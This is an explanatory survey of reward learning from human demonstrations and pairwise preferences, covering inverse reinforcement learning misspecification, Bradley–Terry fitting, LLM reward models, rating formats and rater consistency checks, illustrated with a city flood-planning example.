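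In 2022 Skalse and Abate expected a slightly wrong discount factor to produce a roughly correct reward. In *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024), they show that this isn't guaranteed. Their error scale again runs from 0 to 1, where 1 means the opposite ranking of policies. If the discount factor or the dynamics are wrong by any amount, the error can't be guaranteed to stay below 0.5. The proof uses pairs of rewards that agree at one discount factor and disagree at another, like the two for the pump depot.

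They also prove that if behavior differs even slightly from what the model predicts, the error can be close to 1. This applies to every human model in which behavior changes smoothly with the reward, including the softmax. One reason is that their error scale ignores how strong a preference is. Suppose an official closes a bridge 50.1% of the time, which at β = 1 means a preference of 0.004 for closing it. If the observed rate is 49.9% instead, the inferred preference reverses. Their scale counts this as the largest possible error, although the official hardly cares either way.

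Hong and colleagues measure the change in the reward's numbers, so they would count the same reversal as tiny. Skalse and Abate object that when all of a reward's numbers are close to zero, flipping their signs barely changes them but reverses every preference. They also point out that more than one reward usually fits the data, and that Hong and colleagues leave open how often log-concavity holds.

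Which result matters more depends on which rewards the learner is allowed to infer. A city that fits three or four weights on a known scale has already ruled out most of the strange rewards in Skalse and Abate's proofs, while a large neural network that could represent almost any reward has not.

### Options the demonstrator never had

A person who is short of time may also consider only a few of the options. Freedman, Shah and Dragan (2020), in *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference*, give the example of a shopper who buys expensive peanuts in flashy packaging because they didn't notice the cheaper, larger packet. A robot that assumes the shopper compared both will infer that the shopper prefers flashy packaging, high prices and fewer peanuts.

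In the worst cases, the learner infers the opposite of the truth. Suppose pumps, sandbags and waiting give 9, 6 and 3 points of protection and cost 9, 6 and 3 points. An official who cares only about protection has no working pumps, so she chooses sandbags over waiting. With β = 1, this choice is e³, or about 20, times as likely to come from an official who cares only about protection as from one who cares only about keeping costs down. If the learner instead models the choice as being between pumps and sandbags, choosing sandbags is about 20 times as likely to come from the official who cares only about keeping costs down.

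Freedman and colleagues simulated several kinds of mistake about which options a person had, in small grids where a robot has to reach a goal and may have to cross lava. They measured how much reward the robot lost by using the wrong set of options. The median loss was zero for every kind, so a typical mistake didn't change the robot's behavior. The largest losses came when, as in the sandbag example, the learner's set included a best option that the person didn't have and left out options that the person did have.

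Some mistakes about which options the person considered are provably harmless on average. If the person would choose the same option from two sets, and the learner is equally likely to mistake either set for the other, the gains and losses cancel out. Real mistakes may well be more common in one direction, though. In another simulation, the person considered only routes that ended at the goal, and so demonstrated a long route through lava. The learner wrongly treated a route that avoided the lava as one the person had rejected, and its estimate of the reward was very poor.

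A city can avoid much of this error by recording which options were available and which ones the official considered. Recording this takes a few minutes after a flood, and the information is nearly impossible to reconstruct from the official's actions alone.

### Whether behavior can separate values from biases

*Occam's Razor Is Insufficient to Infer the Preferences of Irrational Agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2018) argues that learning a demonstrator's bias from the same data as the reward, instead of assuming the bias, requires further assumptions. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra and colleagues, 2019) gives a short version of the proof. It treats behavior as the output of a planner, a procedure that turns a reward into actions. For any reward, there is a planner that ignores the reward and always produces the observed actions, so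 every reward fits the data perfectly, however much data there is.

Preferring simple explanations doesn't ensure that the learner finds the true one, because bad explanations can be simple too. A planner that maximizes a reward and one that minimizes the negative of that reward behave identically, and their descriptions differ by little more than a minus sign. A planner that just produces the observed actions doesn't need a reward, so its description is hardly longer than a description of the behavior. The true explanation also has to account for the behavior, so it can't be much shorter, and it may be longer because it includes what the person wants and how they think. Skalse and Abate write that such degenerate solutions always exist for a learner that favors joint simplicity of the planner and reward.

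The argument rules out learning only from behavior and simplicity, and Shah and colleagues reply by adding assumptions. They first assume that a person plans the same way across similar tasks. This isn't enough, because someone could be minimizing the wrong reward in all of them. They therefore also assume either that the person is close to optimal or that the learner knows the true reward in some of the tasks.

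The first assumption rules out the minimizer, but it doesn't help with the flood officer. An officer who plans perfectly and doesn't value the power supply is closer to optimal than one who values it and plans badly, so the assumption favors the wrong explanation. Known rewards are more useful here. The city could run a drill in which everyone agrees that the distant site is worth 3. If the officer still goes to the drain, poor planning is the better explanation. The drill is informative only if the officer plans the same way during a real flood, but Shah and colleagues acknowledge that people probably have different biases in different tasks.

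Another approach is to gather other evidence, such as by asking the officer what the power supply is worth. Skalse and Abate also recommend combining demonstrations with other data. This seems right to the extent that the person's answer is more reliable than their planning, which is again an assumption that the behavior can't confirm.

### Learning the bias in practice

Shah and colleagues tested both versions on 12 simulated demonstrators in grid mazes. The demonstrators were a perfect planner, five planners with different biases, and a copy of each of these six with random errors added. A neural network learned to imitate how each demonstrator planned, and the learner searched for the rewards that would make the network reproduce the demonstrations. When some rewards were known, the learner trained the network on 7,000 mazes with known rewards and then inferred the rewards in 1,000 more.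 When no rewards were known, it started with a network trained to plan well and adjusted the network and the rewards together.

The scores below show how much reward a perfect planner would get by following the inferred reward, as a percentage of the maximum.

| Demonstrator | Assume perfect planning | Assume softmax | Learn bias, some rewards known | Learn bias, start near optimal | Exact planner, no learned bias |
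|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of all 12 | 67.0 | 79.7 | 89.5 | 86.4 | 71.9 |
| Perfect | 87.3 | 73.9 | 86.9 | 88.5 | 98.1 |
| Short-sighted | 82.8 | 77.0 | 81.0 | 82.6 | 87.5 |
| Short-sighted, with random errors | 77.7 | 90.8 | 95.6 | 91.9 | 83.4 |
| Overconfident, with random errors | 7.0 | 84.1 | 79.2 | 86.3 | 8.7 |

Learning the bias did better on average than either fixed assumption. Starting from a good planner was essential when no rewards were known, since the average score without it was 2.6%.

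Shah and colleagues conclude that the benefit of learning the bias is much smaller than the loss from using a neural network, which plans only approximately. Their results support this for demonstrators without random errors, where an exact planner with no learned bias scored between 87.5% and 98.9%. But when demonstrators made random errors, the exact planner did worse than learning from known rewards in five of six cases, sometimes far worse. Real people make random errors, so the case for learning the bias may be stronger than the paper suggests. However, all the demonstrators were simulated, and 7,000 tasks with known rewards are far more than a city could provide.

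Choosing a specific bias by hand needs less data, but the choice can be wrong. Shah and colleagues describe a student who expects a paper to take two weeks, starts a month early and still misses the deadline. The student underestimates how long work takes, but a learner that assumes the student overvalues short-term rewards might infer that the student enjoys writing late at night.

### Inferring how far someone planned

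A middle course is to assume that people plan sensibly until they run out of time, and to infer from the data how far they got. Jacob, Gupta and Andreas (2023), in *Modeling Boundedly Rational Agents with Latent Inference Budgets*, do this by giving each decision a planning budget, such as the number of steps the person looked ahead. The learner doesn't observe the budget, so it averages over the possibilities:

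$$P(\text{action}) = \sum_{b} P(\text{budget } b)\; P(\text{action} \mid \text{reward}, b)$$

Trying every possible planning budget would be slow if the learner had to plan from scratch for each one. Jacob and colleagues use planning methods that can stop at any point and return their best answer so far. Planning ten steps ahead then also produces the answers for one to nine steps, so trying every budget takes no more computation than trying the largest.

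In the flood example, suppose the learner thinks the officer is equally likely to plan two steps ahead or fully, and applies the softmax only to full planning. After five choices of the drain, the odds against the power supply being worth 3 are 1.2 to 1, instead of 8,700 to 1. Now suppose that in a sixth flood the crew starts closer, so that both sites are within two steps, and the officer chooses the power supply. The learner becomes 95% confident that the power supply is worth 3, and about 95% confident that the officer plans only two steps ahead. The sixth flood is so informative because it makes planning easier without changing what the officer wants.

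Jacob and colleagues first tested their method on simulated agents that looked 1, 2, 5, 10 or 20 steps ahead in a maze. It inferred how far ahead the agents looked almost perfectly, and it predicted 44% of their next moves, compared with 20% for a softmax model. But this was an easy test, because the agents planned exactly as the method assumed.

The results for real people were much closer. In chess, the method predicted 44.2% of moves when it fitted a separate budget for each level of player strength, compared with 43.8% for a rival model that varied how players explore moves. In a game where one player describes a color to another, it did about as well as the softmax or slightly worse. The inferred budgets in chess rose with the time players had. This suggests that a city could log how long officials had for each decision and fit separate budgets for rushed and unhurried decisions. The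 chess test doesn't show how well the method infers goals, because every player wants to win.

*Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents* (Zhi-Xuan, Mann and colleagues, 2020) models people who plan a little, act, and then plan again. Its simulated agent searches through a limited, random number of future states, follows the most promising partial plan, and searches again when the plan runs out or something unexpected happens. The agent has a rough estimate of the distance to its goal, so it can head in the right direction without a full plan, unlike an agent that sees nothing beyond a fixed horizon.

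The learner keeps a collection of guesses, each consisting of a goal and a partial plan. When it sees a new action, it gives more weight to the guesses that predicted that action, drops the poor ones and extends the plans only where necessary. It can therefore infer a goal from a failed attempt. In one example, an agent wants a blue gem behind two locked doors and uses its only key on the first door, when it should have collected two more keys. The agent can no longer reach the gem, but the learner still infers that the gem was the goal, which a model that assumes goals are always reachable can't do.

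Zhi-Xuan and colleagues report that their method makes more accurate inferences than a Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning method on many tasks, often with orders of magnitude less computation. But the learner has to start with a list of possible goals, so the method is better suited to inferring which site the crew was trying to reach than how many dollars a displaced household is worth.

### Demonstrators who are still learning

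An official's planning may also improve with experience. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* analyzes what an observer can infer from two kinds of demonstrators who improve over time.

The first is a no-regret learner, whose average loss per decision, compared with always taking the best action, shrinks to zero over time. The observer can identify good actions by guessing that the person's latest action is the best one. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, the total loss from following these guesses exceeds the person's own by at most 1. But the observer can't generally learn how good the other actions are. If an official always chooses sandbags, the observer can't tell whether sandbags are the only good option or all the options are equally good. The city could copy this official but wouldn't know what to do if sandbags ran out.

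The second kind applies the softmax rule to an estimate of the reward that gradually becomes accurate. The observer can now recover the whole reward function by counting how often the person takes each action and finding the rewards that would produce those frequencies. If the person's total error after *t* decisions grows no faster than √*t*, the bound on the observer's average error falls roughly as 1/√*t*, so quadrupling the number of decisions roughly halves it. The observer has to know β, and the bound is weak for actions the person rarely takes.

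Neither result applies to the flood officer, who never gets better at looking ahead. Both require behavior to approach either the best action or a softmax around the true values, and according to the paper, the softmax model doesn't capture people's limited ability to plan.

*Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (2026) uses several imperfect demonstrators, none of whom has to improve. It requires an upper limit on how much reward each one loses by acting imperfectly. For each demonstrator, it finds all the reward functions under which the loss stays within that limit, then keeps only those that meet the limit for every demonstrator.

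Suppose the drain is worth 1 point. The first officer chooses it over the power supply and loses at most 2.5 points per decision, so the power supply is worth at most 3.5. A second officer chooses the power supply and loses at most 0.5 points, so it is worth at least 0.5. The resulting range of 0.5 to 3.5 contains the true value of 3. The range is wide, but it depends only on the limits on each officer's losses, not on why they made mistakes. If the city believed that the first officer lost at most 1 point per decision, the range would be 0.5 to 2, which excludes the true value.

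## Fitting a reward to pairwise preferences

Suppose the city asks raters to compare three flood plans, A, B and C, two at a time, with ten comparisons for each pair. A beats B 7 times, B beats C 7 times and A beats C 8 times. The usual way to turn such counts into rewards is the Bradley–Terry model, the softmax rule for two options, which depends only on the gap between their rewards:

$$P(i \text{ beats } j) = \sigma(r_i - r_j) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_i - r_j)}}$$

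With the rationality parameter β at 1, the formula gives a rater a 50% chance of preferring either option when their rewards are equal, a 73% chance of preferring the higher-reward option when the gap is 1, and a 95% chance when the gap is 3. *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model* (Fang, Han and colleagues, 2026) traces the formula, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry formalized in 1952, to a 1929 paper by Ernst Zermelo.

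### From thirty answers to three rewards

If $w_{ij}$ is the number of times plan *i* beat plan *j*, the log-likelihood of the answers is

$$\ell(r) = \sum_{i<j} \big[\, w_{ij} \log \sigma(r_i - r_j) + w_{ji} \log \sigma(r_j - r_i) \,\big]$$

The learner chooses the rewards that maximize ℓ. The slope of ℓ with respect to one plan's reward is the number of comparisons the plan won minus the number predicted from the current rewards. So the learner raises the rewards of plans that won more often than predicted and lowers the rewards of plans that won less often.

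Suppose the fitting procedure fixes C's reward at 0 and starts A and B at 0 too. Each plan is then predicted to win 10 of its 20 comparisons. A won 15, so its reward rises. B won 10, so its reward doesn't change at first, but once A's reward reaches 0.5, B's predicted wins fall to 8.8 and its reward has to rise too. The procedure stops with A at about 1.51 and B at about 0.76, where each plan's predicted wins match its actual wins.

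| Pair | Actual wins out of 10 | Predicted wins |
|---|---|---|
| A over B | 7 | 6.8 |
| B over C | 7 | 6.8 |
| A over C | 8 | 8.2 |

The fit doesn't match the individual pairs exactly, because the model multiplies odds along a chain. Odds of 7 to 3 for A over B and for B over C imply odds of 49 to 9 for A over C, or 8.4 wins in 10, but A won only 8. The fit spreads this mismatch over all three pairs.

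With only thirty answers, the 95% confidence interval for the gap between A and B runs from about −0.4 to 1.9 under the standard large-sample approximation, so the city can't yet rule out that B is the better plan.

### What the answers leave open

As with any softmax model, the zero point of the fitted rewards is arbitrary, and so is their scale if β is unknown. Without a fixed zero point, the fit can't show whether the winning plan is any good, because three excellent plans and three terrible ones can produce the same counts.

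When the reward is a weighted sum of features, *The Missing Coefficients* (2026) fixes the scale by requiring the weights to be nonnegative and add up to 1. Suppose the fit gives a coefficient of 3 to dry homes and 1 to hospital access. The weights are then 0.75 and 0.25, and β is 4. The plans also have to vary enough to separate the weights. If every plan that keeps more homes dry improves hospital access in the same proportion, no number of comparisons will separate the two.

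Comparisons determine the reward gap between two options only if they link those options, directly or through other options, as *ResponseRank* (2025) points out. If raters compare riverside plans only with each other, and harbor plans only with each other, the fit can't rank a riverside plan against a harbor plan.

A plan that never loses causes a different problem. If A had won all 20 of its comparisons, raising its reward would always increase the likelihood, so its fitted reward would grow without limit. According to Fang and colleagues, a unique, finite fit exists if and only if, for every way of splitting the plans into two groups, each group contains a plan that beat some plan in the other. The usual remedy is a penalty on large rewards, or equivalently a prior that favors small ones. For example, with a penalty of half the squared gap between the two rewards, a plan that beats its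 only rival 10 times out of 10 ends up 1.63 ahead, and one that wins 100 out of 100 ends up 3.36 ahead. With few comparisons, then, the size of the lead depends heavily on the penalty.

### Preferences that run in a circle

Suppose A beats B 7 times out of 10, B beats C 7 times out of 10, and C beats A 7 times out of 10. Each plan has won 10 of its 20 comparisons, so the fit gives all three the same reward and predicts that each plan in a pair is equally likely to win. A careful rater could produce this pattern, for example by judging the first pair on cost, the second on safety and the third on speed.

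The Bradley–Terry model also rules out some milder patterns. If A beats B at least half the time and B beats C at least half the time, the model requires A to beat C at least as often as the larger of those two rates. The model becomes more restrictive as the number of plans grows. Twenty plans form 190 pairs, each with its own probability, and the model must fit all 190 with 19 reward gaps.

To find out how much this matters, Xing (2026, *Attention-Limited Reward Learning*) analyzed votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people choose between answers from two language models. Under Bradley–Terry, the log odds around any cycle of options must sum to zero. In 15,001 votes on 32 models, the part of the log odds that broke this rule made up 4.2% of the total sum of squares, while chance alone would produce about 2.5%. The excess is statistically significant, but using a single reward per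 model loses only about 0.001 bits of information per vote after allowing for noise. The votes also pool many people and prompts, which can create cycles even if nobody's own preferences are cyclic.

Xing is more worried about differences that raters fail to notice. A 50–50 split may mean that two plans are equally good, or that one is much better for a reason that is hard to see. Comparisons alone can't distinguish these cases, because they reveal only β multiplied by the reward gap. This doesn't affect the ranking if β is the same for every pair, but if β varies, the fit can put the plans in the wrong order.

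In a version of Xing's example, plans A, B and C have true rewards of 2, 1 and 0. B and C come with matching maps, so raters easily see that B is better. A comes as a long text that is hard to compare with either of them. Out of 100 comparisons per pair, A beats B 60 times, A beats C 60 times and B beats C 88 times. Every majority is right, but when all pairs are compared equally often, Bradley–Terry ranks plans by their total wins, and B has 128 to A's 120. The fitted rewards are 1.10 for B and 0.99 for A. More answers would only make the city surer of the wrong order, but presenting all three plans in the same layout might fix it.

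### Training a neural network on comparisons

Giving each option its own reward works for three plans, and for Chatbot Arena, where each model had been in over 26,000 comparisons on average by 2024. It doesn't work for training a language model. Sun, Shen and Ton (2025), in *Rethinking Reward Modeling in Preference-based Large Language Model Alignment*, note that each answer is usually in only one comparison, and that the reward model has to score answers nobody has compared. The reward model therefore computes the reward from the answer's content, so a comparison between two answers also affects the scores of similar ones.

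Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2025), in *HelpSteer2-Preference*, describe the standard design. It starts from an existing language model and adds one linear layer, which converts the model's internal representation of the end of an answer into a single number. Training then repeats these steps:

1. The network reads the prompt with the answer that the rater chose and computes its reward.
2. It does the same for the answer that the rater rejected.
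3. The training program computes the loss, −log σ(chosen reward − rejected reward), which is the negative of one term in the log-likelihood.
4. It adjusts the network's weights slightly to reduce the loss, usually for a batch of comparisons at a time.

If the chosen answer has a reward of 0.2 and the rejected one 0.5, the network assigns the rater's choice a probability of 43%. The loss is 0.85, and the gradient that widens the gap in favor of the chosen answer is proportional to 1 − 0.43 = 0.57. If the chosen answer's reward is already 3 points higher, this factor is only 0.05. The loss treats every label as correct, so wrong labels need a separate correction.

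Sun and colleagues prove that a suitable network can learn the reward differences if the true reward is smooth enough. Their error bound is loosest for pairs that are far apart in quality, where nearly everyone gives the same answer and the size of the gap barely affects the data. They also argue that Bradley–Terry isn't essential. To pick the best of several answers, a reward model only needs to put them in the right order, so a developer could train an ordinary classifier to predict whether an answer won its comparison and use the classifier's score. Order is enough for a city choosing among plans with known results, but if a plan has a 10% chance of flooding the hospital, the city also needs to know how much worse that outcome is than the others.

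The zero point and scale of a reward model's scores are arbitrary. For example, scores from Wang and colleagues' best model ranged from −33.5 to 2.65 on one benchmark. The researchers warn that a score is meaningful only when compared with the scores of other answers to the same prompt.

### Forced choices, ties and strength of preference

The simplest question format makes the rater pick one of two options. Wang and colleagues left out "equally good" to discourage noncommittal answers and make raters look harder for small differences, though raters could mark both answers as invalid. *SoliReward* (2025), which is about video generation, argues that forcing a choice between similar options adds noise. It acknowledges that a tie option has problems too, because it's hard to define how close two options must be to count as equal.

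Forcing raters to choose between equal plans does little harm if they guess at random. Their answers split about evenly, as they should, and the city has only wasted some time. But guesses that favor the first plan on the page, or the longer one, will look like real preferences.

Discarding ties loses information and can exaggerate a preference. Suppose 20 raters compare two plans, and 7 prefer the first, 3 prefer the second and 10 call it a tie. Without the ties, the reward gap is ln(7/3) = 0.85. If each tie counts as half a win for both plans, the gap is ln(12/8) = 0.41. Fang and colleagues list extensions of the model that give ties their own probability. In the Chatbot Arena data that Xing used, 31% of votes were ties, so the way ties are handled can affect a large share of the answers.

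Raters can also state how strongly they prefer an option. In Wang and colleagues' dataset, they chose between "slightly better", "better" and "much better". A reward model trained without these labels scored 91.5% on RewardBench, a benchmark of 2,985 comparisons. Multiplying the loss by 1, 2 or 3 according to the label raised this to 92.7%. Subtracting the same number from the reward gap, which pushes the network to separate strongly preferred answers by at least that much, didn't help. Multiplying the loss amounts to showing the network a "much better" pair three times, so it doesn't assume that the labels measure reward.

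*Beyond Ordinal Preferences* (2025) likewise found that people preferred language models trained on strength-of-preference data. It suggests other ways to measure strength, such as asking what raters would pay from a fixed budget or which lottery they would choose. The city could ask whether an official would give up plan B for a 50% chance of plan A and a 50% chance of plan C. The answer would show whether the official values B more or less than the midpoint between A and C, which a rating of "much better" can't show.

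### Rating one option at a time

A rater can also score each option separately, say from 1 to 5. Unlike a comparison, this lets the rater mark two plans as equally bad. Kharyal, Muslimani and Taylor (2026), in *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error*, use such ratings to train robots. An earlier method, RbRL, gave each rating class a range of total reward and pushed every trajectory in the class towards the middle of its range. Kharyal and colleagues object that this erases real differences within a class. They propose a different procedure:

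1. Take one trajectory from each rating class.
2. Add up the rewards that the network predicts along each of them.
3. Rank the totals, using a smoothed version of ranking that allows the network to learn from small changes.
4. Adjust the network to reduce the average squared difference between ranks and ratings.

If three trajectories have ratings of 1, 2 and 0, and the network ranks them 0, 2 and 1, the loss is (1 + 0 + 1) / 3 = 0.67. Kharyal and colleagues prove that a reward minimizes this loss if and only if it puts the classes in the right order, provided the ratings contain no errors and the network can represent the true reward.

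In four of six simulated robot tasks, their method reached significantly higher final performance than RbRL and three comparison-based methods. But a program produced the ratings by dividing the true reward into ranges, so they had none of the inconsistency that makes human ratings difficult to learn from. In the study with people, eight participants used between 4 and 12 rating classes. Their method still beat RbRL, but the study didn't include comparisons, so it can't show which format is better for human raters.

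In *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor*, Zhao, Lin and colleagues (2026) collected both pairwise comparisons and ratings from the same 15 experts, five for each of three genres. The experts judged 150 Chinese paintings on five qualities, such as composition and brush technique. Their rankings agreed more closely when derived from comparisons (Kendall's W of 0.795, where 1 is perfect agreement) than from ratings (0.697). For each quality, an expert compared a painting about 24 times but rated it only once. This could explain the difference, though Zhao and colleagues report that the advantage remained when they equalized the number of judgments.

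They then combined ratings with comparisons. Paintings whose ratings the experts agreed on served as fixed points on the 1-to-5 scale, and comparisons determined the order of the rest. Two fitting methods gave nearly identical scores with these fixed points and diverged without them. A city could do the same by having raters agree on one barely acceptable plan and one excellent plan, which would give the comparisons a meaningful zero point and scale.

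### Comparisons against rubrics

Raters can also score an option against a rubric. In *JudgmentBench*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) compared rubrics with pairwise preferences on 30 legal tasks, such as drafting a client email about a merger. For each task, they had a language model write answers at three levels of quality by asking for "excellent", "good" or "intermediate" performance on qualities such as depth, precision and nuance. Fifty-one practicing attorneys then judged the answers, alternating between tasks with a rubric from legal experts and tasks with pairwise comparisons.

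For each task, Yang and colleagues pooled the attorneys' judgments and checked whether the result put the three levels in the intended order. The mean rank correlation was 0.908 for comparisons and 0.150 for rubrics. Comparisons were also faster, taking a median of 1.92 minutes, compared with 4.73 for rubrics.

Pooling makes the comparisons look more accurate than any single one was. A single comparison matched the intended order 66.9% of the time, compared with 54.2% for rubric scores. Each pair of levels in each task had about 17 comparisons, and a majority of 17 independent raters who are each right 66.9% of the time would be right about 93% of the time. Pooling can't correct a rubric that measures something other than the intended order. Answers from different levels got the same score on a given criterion about three-quarters of the time.

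Length explains much of the result. A rater who always picked the longer answer would have matched the intended order 99.3% of the time. Yang and colleagues therefore had 12 of the attorneys judge 300 of their pairs again, with the weaker answer replaced by a longer one. The share who preferred the excellent answer fell from 70.3% to 43.7%. If being longer helped the excellent answer as much as being shorter hurt it, length accounts for about 66% of its original advantage over chance, and the success rate with length balanced out would be 57.0%. That isn't far above the rubrics' 54.2%, although the figures come from different sets of judgments. Some of the extra length may also have been useful analysis.

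The quality of the rubric also matters. *RubricBench* (2026) found that AI raters did persistently worse with their own rubrics than with rubrics written by people. But even a weak rubric shows why one plan scored higher than another, which a city may have to explain to residents.

### Weighing the formats

*Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning* (Dsouza and Kovatchev, 2025) found no evidence that pairwise preferences are of higher quality than single ratings. Its 33 annotators, from a graduate computer science course, judged 720 pairs of chatbot answers in both formats at different times. Agreement between raters on which answer was better was 0.40 for direct comparisons and 0.38 for preferences worked out from ratings, using a kappa that is 0 for chance and 1 for perfect agreement. But the formats weren't interchangeable, since the same person's ratings and direct choice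 gave the same result in only 60% of cases.

| Study | Alternative to comparisons | Measure | Comparisons | Alternative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yang and colleagues | Rubrics | Correlation with intended order, pooled | 0.908 | 0.150 |
| Yang and colleagues | Rubrics | Single judgments that match intended order | 66.9% | 54.2% |
| Zhao and colleagues | Ratings | Agreement among experts (Kendall's W) | 0.795 | 0.697 |
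| Dsouza and Kovatchev | Ratings | Agreement between raters (kappa) | 0.40 | 0.38 |
| Wang and colleagues | Ratings | Accuracy of the trained reward model | 92.7% | 93.0% |

These results conflict less than they seem to. JudgmentBench tested rubrics, not overall ratings, and measured whether raters recovered an order the researchers had built in. Dsouza and Kovatchev measured whether two raters agreed, which can happen when both make the same mistake. The near-tie in Wang and colleagues' reward models is also weaker evidence than it seems. Their raters scored both answers just before comparing them, which probably made the two kinds of data more alike.

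Comparisons are a reasonable default for ordering a short list of plans, but the evidence that they beat simple ratings is mixed. Using both may be better than using either alone. When Wang and colleagues trained a model on ratings and then on comparisons with strength labels, it scored 93.7%, higher than models trained on only one format. One reason may be that comparisons pick up differences too small for a five-point scale. In 45.5% of pairs where both answers had the same helpfulness rating, raters still consistently preferred one of them.

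## Checking whether raters are consistent

Fitting a reward function to people's answers assumes that the answers reflect stable preferences, but sometimes they don't. In 1964, Philip Converse found that many people who answered the same political question months apart gave essentially random answers. Survey researchers use the term "non-attitudes" for cases where a person has no opinion but answers anyway, to be cooperative or to avoid looking ignorant.

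A constructed preference is one that a person works out on the spot from whatever comes to mind. For example, people choose differently when told that a treatment has a 90% survival rate than when told that it has a 10% mortality rate. An official who has never thought about whether to protect the library or the sports hall may pick the library after reading about its archive, and the hall after reading that it doubles as a shelter. Both answers are based on real reasons, so they carry some information about what the official values, while a non-attitude carries none.

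To tell which kind an answer is, the city has to ask for the same judgment again after changing something that shouldn't affect it.

### Repeat the same question

The simplest check is to show raters some pairs twice. Ghafouri and colleagues recommend repeating 5–8% of each rater's items, with at least 20 other items in between, and collecting at least 15 to 20 repeats per rater. In their example, a job with 10,000 ratings costs $5,000, and repeating 5% of them adds $250. Repeats add proportionally more to small jobs. If each of the city's raters compares 60 pairs of plans, 20 repeats add a third to the work. Even 20 repeats give only a rough estimate of consistency, since a rater who gives the same answer on 16 of them could have a long-run consistency rate anywhere from 58% to 92%.

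Repeated questions can expose raters who answer at random, but the city shouldn't expect perfect consistency. A rater with a weak preference who picks plan A over plan B 75% of the time will give the same answer twice only 62.5% of the time. The repeats should therefore include some pairs with an obvious winner, where a weak preference is much less likely to explain a changed answer.

Raters' consistency varies a lot between tasks. Scholer and colleagues, cited in *The Crowd is Made of People* (Thomas, Kazai and colleagues, 2022), found a 15–24% chance that a rater would label a near-identical copy of a document differently. The single annotator in *Correction as Annotation* (2026), who marked the grammar of medieval Latin, made the same decisions on repeated phrases more than 99% of the time. According to the paper, repeated phrases are the easiest place to be consistent, so this rate is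 an upper limit for the whole text.

Repeating a question on another day is a harder test, because the rater's circumstances may have changed. Thomas and colleagues found that average scores at the search engine Bing, on a 100-point scale, ranged from 3.8 points below the overall mean to 2.7 points above it depending on the hour, and were lowest late at night. If the city collects ratings in batches, repeating some pairs across batches will show whether scores have drifted.

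### Swap the order

Some raters favor whatever is on one side of the screen. Thomas and colleagues showed 1,000 untrained raters two pages of search results that were identical except that one had a neon green background, which made the text hard to read. When the green page was on the left, 32% preferred it, compared with 21% when it was on the right. Among experienced raters comparing ordinary pages, being on the left gave a page an advantage of only about 2%.

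Randomizing the order is easy and stops a rater's habit of choosing the first or second option from favoring a particular plan in the pooled data. It doesn't identify the raters who have the habit. In *Automated Concept Discovery for LLM-as-a-Judge Preference Analysis* (2026), people chose the second of two chatbot answers almost exactly half the time, but raters who favored the first answer could have canceled out raters who favored the second.

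To check individual raters, the city has to show each of them some pairs in both orders. A rater who picks the left plan both times has contradicted themselves, but someone guessing at random will also pick the same side twice in half of the pairs. The city should therefore count left-left and right-right answers separately. Getting six of one kind and none of the other suggests that the rater favors one side, while getting three of each suggests guessing. AI raters need this check too. In *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* (2026), four language models picked the same side twice in 24% to 53% of pairs when they had to choose.

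Raters may choose the first answer more often than the second without being biased toward its position. Dsouza and Kovatchev's raters preferred the first answer 43% of the time and the second 37%. But when the same raters scored the answers one at a time, they gave the top rating to 23% of the first answers and 16% of the second, so the first answers were probably just better.

The city can save money by repeating a pair in reverse order, which tests both whether the order affects the rater's answer and whether the answer changes over time. But if the answer does change, the city won't know which of the two was responsible.

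### Reword the question

The next check is to ask raters for the same judgment in different words, to find preferences that depend on the phrasing. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest writing alternative versions of 10–15% of the items. For example, "How dangerous is this prompt?" is a fair alternative to a question about how harmful it is, but replacing "accurate" with "accurate and complete" isn't fair because it adds a criterion.

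If half the raters see each version, the check needs no extra ratings, but it only shows whether the wording matters on average. Finding out which raters it affects requires showing each person both versions, preferably on different days. Most of the work is writing the pairs. Ghafouri and colleagues estimate that 1,000 pairs take two to four hours of skilled work, but that is less than 15 seconds per pair, which is surely too low.

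Changing the answer format is a more drastic kind of rewording. Dsouza and Kovatchev found that people's ratings matched their own direct choices 60% of the time, barely more often than two different people's direct choices matched each other (59%). Correcting for chance widens this gap somewhat.

### Look for circular preferences

A rater who prefers A to B, B to C and C to A has contradicted themselves without answering any question twice. *Aligning Intraobserver Agreement by Transitivity* (Amidei, 2020) proposes counting these cycles as a way to check consistency with less work than repeating questions. This requires no extra comparisons if raters already compare all three pairs in a group of three plans.

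The check is weak when raters have to pick a winner, because random answers avoid a circle 75% of the time. If ties are allowed and raters choose at random among the three possible answers, the figure falls to 48%. When raters must pick a winner, one with an 80% chance of picking the better plan in each pair avoids a circle in 84% of groups, only nine points more than someone who guesses. Repeated questions show a much clearer difference, since the first rater would match their earlier answers 68% of the time and the guesser 50%.

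A circle also needn't be a mistake if the rater judged the pairs on different criteria, so Amidei considers the measure less suitable for vague questions, such as those about overall quality. Some bad raters, such as one who always picks the longest plan, never produce a circle.

### Compare answers to related questions

The last check uses questions whose answers should be consistent with each other. A rater who would spend $2 million to protect 100 homes should also spend it to protect those homes and 50 more. A rater who accepts the first but not the second probably isn't reading carefully or has no settled view. These questions can replace some of the ordinary ones, so the main extra work is writing them and deciding which combinations of answers are consistent.

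Judging whether a rater is consistent is easy when one option is better in every respect, but harder when two questions only seem to involve the same value. If a rater wants a flood wall for the poorest district but opposes subsidizing its residents' insurance, the two answers may reflect different views about walls and subsidies rather than an unstable view about poverty.

### What agreement between raters can show

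All these checks compare a rater's answers with that same rater's other answers. Researchers more often report how well different raters agree with each other. *Consistency is Key* (2023), a review of language-processing research, found that researchers rarely report how well a rater's answers agree over time.

Two raters will sometimes agree by luck. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

$$\kappa = \frac{\text{observed agreement} - \text{chance agreement}}{1 - \text{chance agreement}}$$

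Suppose two raters agree on 70% of pairs, and each picks the first plan half the time. Chance alone would give 50% agreement, so kappa is (0.7 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5) = 0.4. If each rater instead picked the first plan 90% of the time, chance agreement would be 82%, and 90% observed agreement would give a kappa of only 0.44.

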